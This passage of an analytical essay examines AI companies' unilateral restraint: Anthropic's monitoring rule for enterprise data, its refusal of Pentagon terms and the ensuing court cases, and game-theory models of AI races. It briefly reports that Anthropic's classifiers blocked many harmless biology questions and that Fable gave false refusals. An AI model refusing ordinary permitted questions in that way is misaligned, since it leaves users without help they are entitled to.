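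A dishonest customer will not report itself, so the alert is useful only if the AI company also receives one and is willing to act on it. Both companies do receive alerts, but a dishonest customer can claim that the flagged work was a security test, and the company can't check that claim unless the customer hands over the text.

The customer has to trust that the software examining its data sends out only what the AI company has promised. In a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, discussed ways to replace some of this trust with proof. One is confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. Another is remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software that hardware is running. Tetali listed appeals, incidents and software updates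 among the unsolved problems.

### Exploiting restraint or finding a cheaper design

Through the summer, OpenAI sold zero data retention with checks that, by its own later account, could miss the most serious kinds of misuse. Its new monitoring system was still in testing when it advertised against Anthropic's rule on August 19. A bank that switched to OpenAI that week would have avoided Anthropic's monitoring before the system OpenAI promised was ready.

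In OpenAI's defence, its models on sale that summer may have needed less monitoring, and Anthropic itself applied the rule only to its most capable models. That defence weakened on September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had worried in August might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing the same month, but its documentation still lists ordinary zero data retention as a separate option.

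Once the new system is running, the charge of exploitation is much less convincing. OpenAI gets most of the detection with much less burden on the customer, and mainly loses the ability to read flagged conversations. Anthropic settled on nearly the same design after months of work with its own customers, which suggests that it too considered the loss acceptable. Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the company to hold the alert, but by November his description of OpenAI fit Anthropic as well.

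Part of the disadvantage Anthropic took on with the rule therefore came from launching early. It could have withheld Fable 5 from these customers until they could store the data themselves, or sold it to them without the monitoring, as it later did. Instead it chose a cruder safeguard that was ready in June, much as it had with the classifiers that blocked many harmless biology questions. Competition then gave both companies a reason to find a safeguard that customers disliked less. This worked because the customers objected to where the data went and who could read it, not to catching attackers.

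### The evidence of lost customers

Nobody has published a count of customers who left Anthropic over the rule. The most vivid testimony comes from an anonymous consultant quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), who said that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" and that the industry "totally rejected" the rule. His company works closely with Anthropic, so he had little reason to exaggerate its troubles, but he was describing anger, which doesn't always make customers leave.

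Many companies had other choices. A company could stay on an older Claude model with zero data retention. It could also accept storage in a single workspace, use Fable there for work that wasn't confidential, and keep the old terms everywhere else. If it already paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, as many businesses do, it could send its confidential work to OpenAI without leaving Anthropic. That would reduce Anthropic's revenue but not its number of customers.

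Large customers could also bargain. Anthropic says it discussed the new system with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators think could threaten the global financial system if it failed. These firms wanted Fable enough to spend time making it usable. But Anthropic chose which of them to quote, and its announcement was unlikely to include a firm that had already left.

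OpenAI had only a short time to win customers on this point alone. Fable was on sale with the rule in full force for about nine weeks, from June 9 to June 12 and from July 1 until the exemption of September 1. OpenAI's new offer was public for only the last 13 days of that period. The rule still applied after September 1 to smaller firms that did not qualify for the exemption, so they had more time to grow impatient with it.

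Revenue figures are weak evidence of whether the rule drove buyers away. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had grown more slowly than Anthropic in the second quarter, but Fable was on sale for only three days of that quarter, which ended on June 30. Kharazian gave the data rules as only one of the reasons for OpenAI's faster growth later in the summer. Fable's false refusals and its sudden withdrawal in June could also have driven buyers away. Ramp's data cannot separate these causes, and it leaves out many of the big regulated companies that had the most reason to object to the rule.

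A better test would compare regulated and unregulated customers. If the rule drove buyers away, banks and hospitals should have bought less of Fable than other companies of similar size, and the gap should have narrowed after September 1. The price of Fable and the quality of OpenAI's models would have affected both groups. Anthropic has the figures to run this comparison but has not published the results.

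Some companies unhappy with Anthropic may not have switched to OpenAI. Forlini found businesses turning to open models they could run on their own machines, partly because they feared any leading AI company would absorb their trade secrets. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can monitor those machines for misuse. The open models may be less capable, and the businesses have to run and secure them themselves. Rob Gregory, the security chief of the consultancy Optiv, described the choice to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility".

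## Refused military contracts and the firms that took them

Businesses that disliked Anthropic's data rule could take their confidential work to OpenAI. The US military has likewise found other suppliers when an AI developer refused its requests, in 2018 and again in 2026. The second time, the government also tried to stop other customers from buying from the company that had refused.

### Project Maven

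In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. After about 4,000 employees signed a letter objecting to the work, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles and promised in them not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

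Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, took over much of Google's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google did not necessarily give up a contract of that size, because Maven had by then grown from a tool for analysing footage into a broad system for planning and targeting.

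In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Maven had continued for the whole time the pledge was in force.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Unlike Google in 2018, Anthropic wanted to keep working for the military. According to Amodei, the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer.

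Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the negotiations that ended this relationship. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that the military and its contractors must be free to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

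Amodei gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds, writing that they might one day prove critical to national defence but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He offered to help the Pentagon improve them. He objected to surveillance on principle. AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and he argued that the law had not caught up with this. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore have allowed much of the surveillance he objected to.

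On February 24, 2026, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since Claude could not be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

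The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off Claude within days. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3.

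On March 2, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote the memo that justified the designation and called Anthropic's risk to national security "unacceptable". The Pentagon was still negotiating on the morning of March 4, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, says the contract had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It says the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

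Anthropic had lost its contract for insisting on the first two limits. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could avoid the same conflict, and objected that neither OpenAI nor the government would release the contract. The passages OpenAI did publish suggest an answer. They allow the military to use its models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the term Anthropic had refused. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The original passage on surveillance also relied on existing law. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to them could not loosen the limits.

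OpenAI has a better case on enforcement. It runs the models on cloud servers, controls the classifiers that check requests, and involves its own security-cleared staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not provide. Anthropic had much less control. Lin's ruling describes its limits as purely contractual, because the company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

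OpenAI's controls are useful only if the company is willing to overrule a customer that believes it is acting lawfully. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026) reports that Altman told employees on March 3 that the military was entirely responsible for operational decisions. Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

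OpenAI soon changed the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, describes the main addition as an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of American citizens. The ban covers the use of personal data that the government buys from commercial sources. Amodei had singled out such purchases four days before OpenAI published the new wording. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. However, the ban applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so disputes may arise over information about Americans that the military collects while pursuing something else.

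According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI's rush to make its deal with the Pentagon had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He was describing how the haste appeared, though some reports took the remark as his verdict on the contract itself. In OpenAI's defence, it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

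### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The older law, Section 3252, concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Lin heard the California case, which concerned the older law and the broader orders from Trump and Hegseth. She suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. Her evidence included a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's fear of sabotage had little technical basis, since Anthropic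 cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case under the 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that a company "manipulates" its product when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. He also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

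Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge, thought Congress had meant to protect the government from saboteurs, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Pentagon's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). According to the National Law Review piece, the ruling might also make a software supplier count as a risk if it can cut off customers for not paying their bills.

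The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech or its refusal had caused the ban, but neither found that the company intended to sabotage anything. Although OpenAI and Google stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, some of their employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

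On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The Trump administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, defence contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it for other work.

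### What each company gained and lost

The Pentagon contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at an annual rate of $19 billion in early March, so the contract accounted for at most about 0.5% of revenue. The annual rate had risen by $6 billion in February alone, 60 times the contract's yearly value. Government customers of every kind account for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

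The size of OpenAI's gain is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, writes that OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million. But Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* describes the agreement as an expansion of OpenAI's own $200 million contract to include classified work. Neither article reports how much new money OpenAI received, so they don't establish that Anthropic's $200 million went to OpenAI.

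Consumers favoured Anthropic. On Saturday, the day after OpenAI's deal, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's American App Store, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). By Monday it led on all phone systems in the United States, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Some ChatGPT users called for a boycott. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often on Saturday as on Friday.

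| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon business | Lost a contract worth up to $200 million | Extended its existing contract to classified work, for an undisclosed sum |
| Other government-related business | Feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 | Could compete for customers that dropped Claude |
| Consumers | Rose to first place in Apple's App Store | Uninstalls rose 295% and one-star reviews 775% in a day |

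These percentages look dramatic partly because they compare a single day with the one before. An uninstall figure without a starting number does not show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users left, and most users of either app pay nothing. Anthropic's revenue growth in February is also poor evidence that customers rewarded its refusal, since Amodei refused publicly only two days before the end of the month. Professional users may have cared less than consumers. Kahn reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had more than tripled since early February, and that nobody knew whether the boycott had affected it. Longer-run data would be needed to show whether buyers stayed with Claude.

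### Lost business and punishment

Hegseth could have treated the disagreement as an ordinary commercial one and bought from another company. Anthropic would have lost the Pentagon's business, and OpenAI, Google and xAI could have competed for it. Amodei had accepted this possibility and offered to help the military move to another provider.

Even this ordinary loss would have been larger than the sales Anthropic refused. Its contracts with the Pentagon had never included the two prohibited uses. But the Pentagon would not buy Claude for other purposes unless it could also use it for those two, so Anthropic lost all the intelligence and planning work it was willing to do. A large customer can make a narrow restriction expensive by refusing to buy anything from a company that keeps it.

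The government also tried to stop other customers from buying. Before the deadline, a senior official had told Axios, as quoted in Scientific American, that the administration would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand". An ordinary customer could not order dozens of public agencies and thousands of private contractors to take their business elsewhere.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least ten times the value of the contract. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, so a rival gained business that had nothing to do with the weapons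 or surveillance uses Anthropic had refused.

Most of the feared loss seems not to have happened. Lin's March injunction limited the damage, and the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had climbed above $900 billion since the ban. The strength of its models probably also helped. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might work with Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using it. Anthropic still listed the dispute as a risk in its October prospectus.

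Another company considering a similar refusal has to allow for both kinds of loss. If the contract is worth *C*, and there is a probability *q* that the government will inflict a further loss *P*, then

expected loss = *C* + *qP*.

If *C* is $200 million and *P* is $2 billion, a low reading of "multiple billions", a 10% chance of punishment doubles the expected loss from $200 million to $400 million. A small firm that sells mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its revenue and run out of money before a court ruled in its favour. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. The designation may therefore discourage other suppliers from setting limits even if the courts eventually strike it down.

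### The argument over lawful uses

The government's main argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the country fights because, unlike an AI company, they answer to voters. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. If every supplier could rule out lawful uses, commanders would have to work around the policies of many private firms.

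The military also needs to know in advance what its equipment will do. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Michael said that when he met Anthropic's leaders in December 2025, they suggested that the military could call the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander under attack would not have time to call.

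Michael also argued that the limits make Claude useless to much of the defence industry. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms prohibit weapons development and "battlefield management applications". The terms he described are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, which Lin found it had insisted on.

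Amodei replied that Anthropic did not want to take part in operational decisions. Its exceptions covered broad categories of use, which both sides could agree on before any operation began, and Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also argued that a manufacturer should not knowingly sell a product for a job it cannot do safely, especially when a failure could kill soldiers or civilians.

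Anthropic's reliability argument is the stronger of its two, because the company knows more about Claude's weaknesses than its customers do. It has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit, and the government can fairly say that Congress should decide that. But a company can accept Congress's role and still decline the work, just as a printer may decline to print a lawful pamphlet.

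The government's argument justifies choosing a supplier that accepts its terms, but not telling contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic in work unrelated to the military. Lin and Anthropic both agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. In September, Michael suggested that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms from unconstrained military use (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). But in a free market, a seller can refuse a buyer's terms without losing its other customers as punishment.

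### What the military could still do

At first, the military lost almost nothing from the refusal. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the military switched providers. By September 10, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and it expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Constantin adds that Palantir's work on Maven, the project Google left in 2018, had moved off Claude months earlier.

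No public evidence shows that the refusal stopped a particular operation. OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning to use AI for it. Amodei said the two exceptions had not, to Anthropic's knowledge, held back the military's use of Claude. If both statements are right, Anthropic and the Pentagon were mainly arguing about future uses and who would have the final say over them.

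If the Pentagon wants those uses later, it may find a willing supplier. According to Newser, Altman told employees that he expected xAI, which was also working on classified networks, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." He was guessing about a competitor, but if he is right, Anthropic's refusal may do little to prevent those uses.

Anthropic's refusal probably had more effect on OpenAI's contract. Altman agreed to an explicit ban on domestic surveillance while users were deleting ChatGPT and critics were comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. The ban covers purchased personal data, which Amodei had warned about and which the original published wording did not mention. In July OpenAI said that its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions still applied to its work with the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have led to some protection for Americans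 in OpenAI's contract, but outsiders cannot tell how much without the full text.

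## Game theory and experiments on unilateral restraint

A rival can exploit a careful firm's refusal or follow its example, and OpenAI arguably did some of both with its Pentagon contract. Game theorists have studied what makes a rival do one or the other. Their models reduce an AI race to a few numbers, such as the size of the prize and the chance of a disaster, so they can't predict what a given company will do, but they can help identify which of those numbers matter.

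### A payoff table with a prize and a disaster

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes two firms that develop AI in rounds. In each round a firm either follows safety precautions (SAFE) or ignores them (UNSAFE). Precautions cost *c*, and a firm that ignores them works *s* times as fast. The firms split a benefit *b* from their current products in proportion to their speeds. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, one firm's payoff in a round is as follows.

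| | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is SAFE | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Firm is UNSAFE | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

A firm that ignores safety earns 1.4 more than one that takes precautions, whatever its rival does. Two firms that both ignore safety also earn twice as much as two that both take precautions, so at this stage there is no collective action problem. Precautions appear to have no benefit because the payoff table leaves out the disasters they prevent.

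The full model adds a prize *B* for the firm that finishes the race first and a probability *p* that a firm which always ignores safety suffers a disaster and loses everything. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds. With those values, two careful firms share the prize and each earn 50 + 1 = 51 a round. A careless firm facing a careful one wins the whole prize in two thirds as many rounds, so it averages 150 + 2.4 = 152.4 a round, but if *p* is 60%, it has only a 40% chance of keeping its winnings.

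| | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is SAFE | 51 | 0.6 |
| Firm is UNSAFE | 61 | 31 |

A firm still does better by being careless, whether its rival is careful or careless, but two careless firms now earn 31 each, while two careful firms would earn 51 each. With the disaster included, the previously harmless preference for speed becomes the trap that Askell and colleagues described.

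Whether firms are caught in the trap depends on *p*. When the prize is far larger than everything else in the model, two careful firms do better than two careless ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. But Han and colleagues assume that firms tend to copy whichever competitors are doing well, so carelessness spreads whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, firms would be better off careful but become careless anyway. Below 33%, firms do better in the model if they are all careless, but the model counts only their own payoffs. Including the effects on bystanders might change that threshold.

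Starting out careful and then copying the rival's last move often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it did not help here, because the careless firm keeps the head start it gains in the first round. The length of the race mattered more. When the prize was so distant that each round's ordinary earnings counted for more than the prize, the careful strategies took over even at a disaster risk of 60%. A company that thinks the decisive breakthrough is a year away therefore has more to lose from caution than one that expects to sell software for decades.

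### More rivals and closer rivals

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an earlier model in 2016, in which any number of teams compete and a disaster would ruin all of them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes the model in full. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team's "enmity", *e*, is how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team considers a rival's victory as good as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

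Suppose the leading team is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would then be its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. Staying behind is at least as good as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* (or full safety, if Δ is larger than *e*). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and halving the lead would halve that level to 0.2.

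Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it tends to shrink the leader's lead. If the capabilities of *n* teams are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead over the runner-up is 1/(*n* + 1), and the average risk of disaster is as follows.

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |

This gives some theoretical support to the view that a leading company has more room for restraint than its competitors. It also gives some reason to make defeat less painful. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If two teams with an enmity of 1 each pledge half the prize, and value a donated dollar half as much as a dollar of profit, the risk falls from 67% to 52%.

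*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

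In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. This complicates Anthropic's argument for commercial success, which is partly that revenue pays for safety research.

### Racing and pacing under a shared risk

In the 2016 model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it in response to Amodei's call for pacing that September.

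Each firm's capability, *A*, grows at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1, and sets a threshold that rises over time. While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk does not fall, and may rise, as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whichever of them caused it. Until then, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

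*e* raised to the power (α*A*₁ − β*A*₂),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Firms discount future profits at the rate *r*. Research costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is the disaster.

Racing means moving at speed 1. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, which is perfectly safe. To compare them, Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard λ. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. If two level firms start on the threshold, each firm's future profits, per unit of current profit, are worth

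- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace for ever
- 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race for ever.

Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when λ is at or above (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth that each firm would get if both raced, after subtracting what its rival takes from it. A second, higher cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, the extra growth that one firm gets from racing when its rival will race in any case. The cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)β, the damage that a racing rival does.

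| Effective hazard λ | Possible outcomes | With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is stable, and lasting joint pacing is not | λ below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both stable | λ from 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is stable, and racing at all times is not | λ above 1 |

An outcome is stable if neither firm could gain by changing its plan alone. In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If each expects the other to race, both race, though both would usually earn more if they both paced.

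Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with *r* = 3 and λ = 0.9. From a tie, joint pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 and joint racing 1/2.9 = 0.3448. In their example, however, one firm starts on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If both firms race, the leader gets the same 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If the leader instead slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat until then, because its own progress adds 2 × ½ to the growth rate and the rival's subtracts 1. The leader earns 0.1504 in this period, after discounting, and whatever follows is weighted by 0.5488. Its total depends on what the rival does after catching up.

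| What happens after the rival catches up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both race | 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396 |
| Both pace | 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699 |

If a leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced, a small loss of about 1.5%. If the rival slows down too, the leader gains about 7%. With these numbers, slowing down is a good bet if the leader sees more than about a one in six chance that its rival will stop racing once they are level. Other numbers would change that threshold, but the example shows that restraint can be worth trying when a rival might stop racing, even though it would lose against one that never will.

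In this model, a firm in second place has less reason than the leader to slow down. Only the most capable AI system creates risk, so a follower that slows down doesn't directly make anyone safer. Slowing down also makes the leader less willing to wait, because the wait would be longer. Under the pacing strategy, the follower therefore races until it catches up.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. If the leading model is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety research to catch up means a long period of danger and lost growth for both firms, so even firms willing to pace will race. Pacing is more likely when safety research is faster, the danger is greater and owners are more patient. But if the danger rises steadily with the gap between the leading model and the safety threshold, racing can persist even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

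### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that both firms can see each other's capabilities, but in practice a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag *L*, during which new capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows.

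If the other numbers stay the same and the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever deployed capability is above the threshold, honest pacing is worth 0.4. Under their formula, cheating is worth the following amounts, measured from when its effects first reach the market.

| Lag before the rival finds out | Value of secretly racing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

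Pacing survives lags of up to about 0.61 and collapses at longer ones, even though the danger is the same in every row. The time units are arbitrary, so 0.61 doesn't correspond to any number of months. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, while at or above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag.

Outside evaluators can therefore affect the speed of a race even without the authority to slow it. If they report a company's internal progress before it releases a model, rivals learn of that progress sooner, which makes restraint less risky for them. Fudenberg and Koh give the evaluation group METR as an example.

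Armstrong and his co-authors reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, teams that know more about each other's capabilities can increase the overall risk. Each team sets its safety level only once, so a team that knows its position can calculate how little safety it can get away with. If firms can respond later, the same information lets them detect cheating. Allowing later responses is closer to how AI companies behave, but it is realistic only if a company that detects cheating can speed up quickly.

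### How much one laboratory can achieve

These models use abstract units, so they don't give a sense of scale. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem in months and percentages. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower race is usually safer. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three.

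Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main version, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total risk of catastrophe before a laboratory will accept it. For a rule that binds every laboratory, the answer is just the monthly discount rate, *r*. For a laboratory acting alone, it is

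*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term contains *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is the pull of the prize. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A laboratory acting alone therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as a common rule would.

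In the model, three racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they use 0.06% of their computing power for this research, finish in 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe. If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06% share, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Restraint by one laboratory therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

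Gan's formulas also give the amount a laboratory itself loses by exercising restraint. The payoffs in the table are approximate, with 100 representing each laboratory's expected payoff when all three race.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Chance of catastrophe | Its chance of the prize | Its payoff | Each rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 75% | 33% | 100 | 100 |
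| 10% | 68% | 19% | 99 | 140 |
| 5% | 65% | 14% | 97 | 160 |
| 0.06% | 57% | 1% | 79 | 210 |
| 0.06% at all three | 6% | 33% | 330 | 330 |

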